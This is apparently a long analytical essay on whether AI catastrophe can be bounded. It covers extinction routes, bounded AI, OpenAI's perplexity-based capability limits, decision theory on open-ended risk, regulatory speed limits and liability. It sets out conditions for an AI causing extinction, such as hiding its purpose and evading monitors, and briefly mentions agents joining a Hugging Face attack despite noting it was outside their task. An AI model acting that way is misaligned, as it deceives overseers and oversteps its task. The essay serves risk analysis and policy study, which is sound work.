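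Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles, but some industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes could be enough. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, but an AI system would have to organise the production without international monitors noticing.

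Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction by any route: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. They thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps without meaning to.

The nuclear result resembles the Los Alamos argument about igniting the atmosphere. It compares the number of warheads with the number needed for extinction, and a cleverer attacker can't change that comparison without building more warheads. The limits on pathogens and greenhouse gases are weaker because they depend on people noticing, hiding or refusing to help, and a sufficiently capable system might overcome all three. The study also covered only known dangers. A limit just short of extinction would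 offer little protection, since 800,000 survivors would mean more than eight billion deaths.

Practical skill may also limit misuse. Many biologists think that making a dangerous pathogen takes tacit knowledge, which people learn through laboratory work and can't easily write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that this is a reliable barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may give false comfort. His is a single case, and it involved explosives rather than a virus, but it shows that lack of training doesn't stop everyone. Even if the need for practical skill stops most people, it doesn't limit how much harm the others could do.

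### Defence by other AI systems

People also adapt to new dangers. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) used cybersecurity as its model. Encryption, security software, technical standards and emergency response teams together made the internet safe enough to use, though they didn't remove all the risk. No single law or company did this alone. OpenAI proposed that governments help build something similar for AI.

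AI could do much of the defending. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He called this the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned against letting it become an excuse for recklessness. Defenders can attack their own systems before anyone else does and, unlike attackers, don't have to hide. They might also have more AI systems on their side, if most of the world's AI remained under human control.

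AI may help attackers sooner than defenders. Suppose attackers take 30 days to exploit a newly discovered software flaw and organisations take 20 days to install the repair, so the repair arrives in time. If AI makes the attackers ten times faster and the organisations twice as fast, the attack comes on day 3 and the repair on day 10, leaving a week in which the attack works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly. This makes the problem worse, because hospitals and power companies will be as slow to adopt defensive AI as any other kind. Biological defence is slower still, since a vaccine needs trials and factories.

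Pachocki wrote in November that he doubted alignment and monitoring would keep up if AI sped up training research as much as it might. Defence can greatly reduce the harm from attacks that people have prepared for, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on harm, because the worst case changes whenever attackers or defenders get ahead.

### AI that is useful but too limited for catastrophe

If nothing in the world reliably limits the harm, developers could try to build the limit into the AI system. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, proposes systems capable enough to deliver many of the benefits people want from superintelligence but limited in the abilities that could make them unstoppable. He calls the range of ability between useful and unstoppable the "Goldilocks Zone". Such a system would be very strong in one field and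 weak in most others.

A system is bounded if its designers can show that it won't cause unacceptable damage. To do this, they would assess how large its effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its field of use. The less certain they are about the size of the effects, the more confident they need to be that people can interrupt them.

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It would need to understand chemistry and run experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. An independent person or a simple automated check would approve each experiment in advance. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already fits the description. It has been very useful to biologists and won't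 cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

However, narrow systems can still be harmful. The drug-design system that generated candidate chemical weapons was narrower than this laboratory assistant. Mateusz accepts that in many fields the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that do great damage. He rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, because nobody understands that field well enough to set the bounds.

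He also leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. His evidence that a model can have some abilities without others was that the best models of the time had odd gaps. One could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly. He said it was unclear how long such gaps would last. Pachocki's essay of November 2026 suggests that abilities are harder to separate. It describes conversation, reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity all emerging as developers improved one general process. A company that wanted only the mathematics would have had to hold back the rest deliberately.

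Even if bounded AI works, someone may still build AI without those limits. A commenter on the post argued that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because progress would continue until many groups could build powerful, unaligned AI, and one of them would. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kind of AI is already widely used. If bounded systems supplied most of what customers wanted, the reward for building unbounded ones would shrink but not disappear, and it would be greatest for whoever wanted the abilities that everyone else had given up.

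### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and wants many companies to compete instead of one winning a race. But it says it would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control to get it, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

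The proposal has two principles:

- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can rise as safety, security and alignment techniques earn more confidence, and as people's own abilities grow.
- Before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The standards should be the same for everyone, so that cautious companies don't lose out, but they should allow for different technical approaches and will need some judgement to apply.

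OpenAI's reason for the limits is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If so, solving alignment would not be enough. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the near term, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should be.

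### Perplexity as a yardstick

To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI wants to use a measure called perplexity alongside other tests. A language model works through text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next, and perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit the real text. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those numbers:

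(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39.

Its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. One that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

OpenAI measures this on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. It tests the base model, which is the model produced by pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki gives the following log-perplexities. The third column shows the corresponding perplexities, assuming the logarithms are natural.

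| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

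Most of the ability tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by the time of GPT-4, while perplexity has remained informative throughout. A limit on perplexity would also hold back abilities that no one had thought to test for, which is useful when nobody can list the dangers of a general-purpose system. It would still work if AI systems took over the research. A limit on compute would miss any gain from using the same compute more efficiently, as an employee of METR points out in a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

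But perplexity doesn't show which dangers will appear at which score. Nobody predicted the right-hand column of the table, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be. OpenAI also wants limits relative to people, but perplexity has no reference point for human ability, so a score of 0.70 doesn't measure how far above people a model is.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning can be revealing, as when many of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack wrote beforehand that it was outside their task. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and Pachocki expects the main auditing methods to get worse. Monitorability is a sensible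 place to start because a developer who can't see what a model is doing can't easily show that any other safeguard works. Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to cross the first threshold until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors.

### Problems with the measure

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models can divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 80. A second model predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 80 longer tokens. Its total is also 80, so its log-perplexity is 1.00, and it looks much worse. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove this difference. Training data would still affect the scores,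 since a model that has seen more code like OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better. Companies can make comparison possible by cooperating. With text divided the same way, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length before it answers can greatly improve its abilities without changing its base model's score. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference in this score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. A company near such a limit would have a strong reason to work on reasoning instead. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as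 well could help, but those tests become less useful over time.

The scale may also be misleading near the bottom. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow increasingly large gains in ability between safety reviews.

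Enforcement is another problem. Diario TI points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. It gives governments no specific role, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because they come from the company's private code. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite. It suggested an international authority with the power to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and raised the possibility of a yearly limit on growth in capability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals would accept a shared cap, including the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

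### Is a cap on capability a cap on harm?

A cap on capability limits only one of the things that determine harm. Harm also depends on how many copies are running, what they have access to, who is using them and how well others can defend themselves. If a company goes from running 1,000 agents to running 100,000 equally capable ones, and each agent's chance of causing a serious accident stays the same, the expected number of accidents rises a hundredfold.

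How much a cap would help depends on the route to harm. It would help most against loss of control, because the argument that AI could cause extinction assumes a system that people can't stop, and a less capable system is easier to stop. It would help less against misuse, because models below the cap might already be able to help a terrorist make a weapon. It might do very little against gradual disempowerment, since companies could replace most workers with systems no more capable than those workers.

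A cap could still restore part of the bound on knowledge. If models stayed at one level of capability for several years, testers could learn how those models fail, and what they learned would not go out of date with the next release. But OpenAI intends to raise its limits, so the benefit would last only as long as each pause between thresholds. The safety of each later increase would depend on whether the required demonstration had really shown that the safeguards work.

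A cap also has to hold everywhere. If ten developers could cross the line and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so without anyone noticing in time, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the earlier power-law example, a 40% chance that a $1 trillion cap fails and losses can reach $1,000 trillion raises the expected loss per serious accident from $62 billion to about $837 billion.

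## How should people decide when the worst case is open-ended?

Any cap on the harm from AI might fail, so people have to decide how fast to build it without a reliable worst case. Economists usually approach such decisions with cost-benefit analysis, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a dam would produce electricity worth $2 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a flood that costs $100 billion. The expected loss from flooding is $100 million, so the dam is worth building if construction costs less than $1.9 billion.

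Multiplying the damage from each possible flood by its probability and adding the results works even with poor estimates for the most extreme floods, provided those floods are so unlikely that they hardly affect the total. An analyst can stop the list at some very bad flood and still get roughly the right answer. With a fat-tailed distribution, the answer depends on where the list stops. Weitzman (2009) showed how badly the method can then fail in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

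### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, studied what happens to a cost-benefit calculation when nobody knows how widely the outcomes might vary. His "dismal theorem" has four steps:

1. Let C be people's future consumption after subtracting the damage from a catastrophe, and let today's consumption be 1. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less. A standard way to express this is to value the extra unit at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and people have lost 90% of their consumption, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to them.
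2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with average μ and a known spread s. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption, before any discount for time, is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). This may be large, but it is finite.
3. In practice nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that the true spread is wider. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a curve with a much fatter tail.
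4. In that tail, probability falls too slowly to offset the rising value of what people have lost, so the average is infinite.

For example, suppose we measure a catastrophe by how many times in a row consumption falls tenfold, and the probability falls as the tenth power of that count. Two tenfold falls are then about 1,000 times less likely than one, but 21 are only 1.6 times less likely than 20. If η is 2, each further fall makes a unit of consumption 100 times more valuable, so beyond a certain point each worse catastrophe adds more to the average than the one before. More observations don't solve the problem, because the tail stays too fat after any finite number of them.

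Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up everything they have now to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by putting a large but finite figure on what society would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that figure. In his climate example, he drew on 22 studies to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, and stressed how crude both numbers were. He argued that vague estimates of terrible outcomes deserve more attention than precise ones, because the vagueness raises the expected loss.

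Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In particular, the harm people suffer must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Nobody seems to behave as if that were true, since a person who did would pay almost anything to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar objection in 2011. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has a maximum, the average is finite, and a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending than a thin one.

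These replies remove the infinity, but the result still depends on where the maximum is set. If η is 2 and consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, an extra unit of consumption is never worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. A one-in-a-million chance of falling that far adds 0.01 to the average. If the floor is 0.01% of today's level, the same chance adds 100. No experiment can show which floor is right, and it's unclear what level of consumption would represent human extinction. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal theorem. That is reasonable, because an analyst who can't limit the worst case still has to choose a number for it.

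### Repeated chances of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues, whose paper on the precautionary principle distinguished local from global harm, argue for caution without needing such a number. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. A person will probably survive taking a small chance of ruin once, but almost certainly won't if they keep taking it. If the chance of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 years, it is less than 1%. Large gains in the good years don't help, because nobody survives ruin to benefit from them.

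Taleb and colleagues would therefore use cost-benefit analysis for local harms and a stricter rule for anything that could ruin the whole world. Under that rule, the people proposing an action have to show that it is safe, and uncertainty counts against them.

The argument depends on people taking the risk again and again without reducing it. If the 1% yearly risk fell steadily, halving every ten years, the chance of surviving forever would be about 86%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates dangers that accumulate over time, such as asteroid strikes, from those that come with a single event, and puts the creation of superintelligence in the second group because a successful system could prevent later disasters. On this view, a 10% risk from building it does not grow over time. But companies reach new levels of capability one model at a time. If each of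 20 new models had an independent 1% chance of causing ruin, the total risk would be about 18%.

A more basic objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made, is that strict precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Superintelligence might cause human extinction, but without it people might fail to stop an engineered pandemic. A rule against any chance of ruin would therefore forbid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it.

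People can decide whether to delay by comparing the risk that delay adds with the risk it removes. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001 percentage points a year. Even if all the other dangers together came to 10% a century, a year's delay would add about 0.1 points of risk and remove one. These are one person's rough guesses. If they are right, delay is clearly safer, but it would be more dangerous if safety research lowered the risk by only 0.05 points a year.

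### Growth against extinction

McAleese counted only existential risks, although people also want the wealth that AI could bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction they should accept to get it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures a person's yearly wellbeing, or utility, as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, which economists call logarithmic utility.

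Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but when γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed ū. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and today's consumption is 1, utility today is 6. Ten times as much consumption would raise it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone with these preferences wouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. With logarithmic utility, also starting at 6, ten times as much consumption would give 8.3, and a large enough increase in consumption could justify any risk short of certain death.

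In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption. The expected loss from the first year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, compared with a gain of 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when that ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

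| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12%, and nobody in the table should start using AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Reasonable people could disagree about which is closer to the truth, and that difference can change the answer from 40 years of AI to none.

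Poorer people have more reason than richer people to accept risk in exchange for growth. If γ is 2, an American with average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8%. The people who run AI companies are very rich, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious, unless they expect to gain something the model leaves out.

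### When the benefits may be open-ended too

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. If AI succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. Without AI, it grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting, first if the death rate stays at 1% a year and then if AI also halves it.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
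|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction, half of the one in seven calculated above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same improvement without that risk. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk rises to 100%, a result Jones finds unappealing.

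Open-ended benefits can make a cost-benefit calculation fail just as open-ended harm can. If the possible gain and the possible loss are both infinite, their average is undefined. Jones gets finite answers when γ is above 1 because his formula limits the gain and he sets the value of death at zero. In Weitzman's formula, people also become less sensitive to gains as they get richer, but catastrophe pushes their consumption towards zero, where the harm has no limit.

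Longer lives can justify accepting more risk because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. Most of the tolerance for risk in the last two rows of the table comes from this effect, which depends on AI cutting deaths soon after it succeeds. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many would disagree. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

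### What delay costs

Jones's second model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but people could also adopt it later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting could lead to many avoidable deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

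The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A person who wanted to live as long as possible should prefer launching it immediately to never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

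When people can choose the date, Bostrom's basic model compares the yearly chance of dying while they wait with the yearly fall in AI risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at a constant 1 in 40 to match 40 remaining years of life, m₁ is the later death rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

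| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

A long wait isn't justified if safety progress is so slow that waiting is pointless, or so fast that a short wait is enough. Bostrom's models usually favor somewhat longer delays when people discount the future or value extra years less when they already have many. He expects safety research to be most productive once developers have the actual system to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds acceleration abhorrent and rejects the paper as an argument for it.

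Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push the work to the military or to less careful developers, or could turn into a permanent ban. He also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would favor a shorter delay.

All of these results count only the interests of people who are already alive, and Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Leaving out future generations matters because waiting is much riskier for a person than for humanity. Bostrom's model assumes that a person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. The actual average for the next year is nearer 0.8%, because the risk is low for most people now and rises as they age. Humanity's chance of being wiped out by something other than AI is probably far lower. If it is 0.1% a year and AI risk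 falls by 10% a year from 50%, humanity has the best chance of survival with a delay of about 38 years, which brings the risk at launch down to 0.9%. For the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model gives a delay of 9.4 years and a risk at launch of 19%.

The longer figure depends on safety research keeping up the same pace for decades and on a pause lasting that long, both of which are doubtful. But the difference would run in the same direction without those assumptions, because individuals die sooner than civilisations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept higher ones.

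Jones found that the effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. If it doesn't, people who value the future more accept less risk. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction can rise above 90%, because every later generation also gets longer lives. However, this assumes that refusing AI now means never having it. If people can wait, later generations can still get nearly all of the benefit. A ten-year delay gives up only one part in 100,000 of a million-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

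Adding delay to these models is difficult. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses, but Houlden later found an error in the code that calculated them. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

If future generations count, the stakes can be large enough to outweigh every other consideration. Suppose humanity's future could contain 10²⁰ people, and a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future. On average it saves 100 million lives, so by expected value it beats a project that would certainly save a million. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than a certain benefit of any size.

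Fanaticism can favour speed as well as restraint. If someone claimed that building AI sooner had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10³⁰ happy lives, the same reasoning would favour building it sooner. The decision would depend on which speculative scenario had the largest stakes.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Most people do something like this in daily life, but it's dangerous when a risk is repeated. If a company ignored a risk of just under one in a million each time it ran an AI agent, and ran agents ten million times, disaster would be almost certain. The threshold would have to apply to the combined risk from the whole series of decisions, and it's often unclear where a series begins and ends.

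Another remedy is to limit how much any outcome can be worth, as Jones's formula does when γ is greater than 1. But people close to the limit would then refuse a tiny risk even for an enormous improvement. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any consistent way of ranking gambles is either fanatical or, at some point, extremely timid, unless it gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

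The main argument for caution about AI doesn't depend on fanaticism, because the probabilities people discuss are not tiny. McAleese cites one survey in which experts gave an average chance of 18% that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe, and another in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Both surveys are old and the experts may have been wrong, but most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Fanaticism becomes a problem for smaller decisions. If one company delays one model by a month, that might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and whether that justifies the delay depends on how much the future is worth.

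### Choosing a speed

People will probably have to act before they agree on the value of future generations, the chance of extinction or γ. They may find it easier to agree on a pace that gives them time to learn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman take this approach in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023).

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 50. Launching it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous, but would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, about twice as much, because people would launch the technology only if it proved safe. If they could instead launch now and switch off a dangerous technology after losing only 5, launching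 would be worth 8.5, slightly more than waiting. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether people can stop a dangerous technology before it does most of its harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a technology that spreads through many industries. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people learn that a disaster is less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption. Businesses will tend to adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

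In their model, people learn about the risk as time passes. But some dangers show up only when people use a technology, so learning can itself cause harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In each period, a company chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology. The technology is either good, so that society gains as the scale increases, or bad, so that society loses. Nobody knows which at the start, though the company may know more than the regulator. The company also wants to expand further than society would, either because it keeps a larger share of the gains or because others suffer much of the harm.

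Under what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out the path it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself. It then makes that path a ceiling. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the ceiling and faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes above. The ceiling can rise as evidence of safety comes in, or stay where it is if the evidence is unfavorable.

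One proof shows that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the speed limit produces the regulator's best plan. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or the value of waiting to learn more. Since the company is keener to expand than society is, any such reason would make society want to slow down too. A second proof, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, shows that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. The regulator therefore doesn't need to make a promise that people might doubt.

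Under OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, limits would similarly rise as confidence in the safeguards grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs don't show where to set such limits, and they rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

The first assumption is that nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown. This makes early caution valuable, because going too far can't be undone. The assumption is roughly true of a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall every copy. It is less true of a model that runs only on a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. If people can easily reverse a decision, they lose less by going ahead, and the best limit may be looser. But a company that can switch off its model still can't reverse a pandemic that the model helped to start.

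The model also requires the regulator to put a finite value on the harm at every scale. A regulator who thinks the worst case is a $1 trillion loss will choose a different ceiling from one who thinks it is extinction, even if both have seen the same evidence. Small accidents during a slow rollout wouldn't settle their disagreement. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harm grows with scale, which would make a small trial a safe way to learn. But a system that could copy itself or help someone make a pathogen might do its worst damage during the trial.

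Finally, the model has only one company, which obeys the limit because the penalty for breaking it is effectively infinite. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. With several companies, each has to consider what the others will do while it waits.

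## Why do companies build AI that they say could cause catastrophe?

When a company delays a model, it gives up revenue immediately, but most of the benefit of the lower risk goes to people outside the company. This helps explain why some companies that warn about advanced AI also build it. In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Investors still paid more for the shares than Anthropic had expected.

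The people who run these companies also think they can keep the risk low. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the odds of catastrophe depend on how carefully developers train and test their models, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out if he were wrong. But even a company that estimated the risk correctly would have a financial reason to accept more of it than the public would.

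### A ceiling on the company's loss

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay everything a court orders it to. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything either way.

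Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the damage. The best choice for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company whose assets, y, are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little on care. It may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

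Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion can spend $10 billion to delay a model, and the delay would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss without the delay | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss with the delay | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Benefit of the delay | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |

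The delay would gain society $40 billion, net of its cost, but it would lose the company $7.5 billion, so the company doesn't delay. The company would have to be worth at least $2 trillion to recover the cost of the delay.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted the delay as reasonable care, it would remove the company's liability instead of halving it, and any company worth more than $1 trillion would choose to delay. Shavell likewise found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful. This advantage depends on courts knowing what counts as reasonable care, which is hard when developers disagree about how to make a model safe.

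The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to bring one. Executives would still want to avoid their own deaths and those of their families. But they bear only a tiny part of the danger to eight billion people, while their share of the profits may be large.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The paper considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that, but many start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic has since raised several times that amount. The conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but no AI company could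 pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

### What the companies stand to gain

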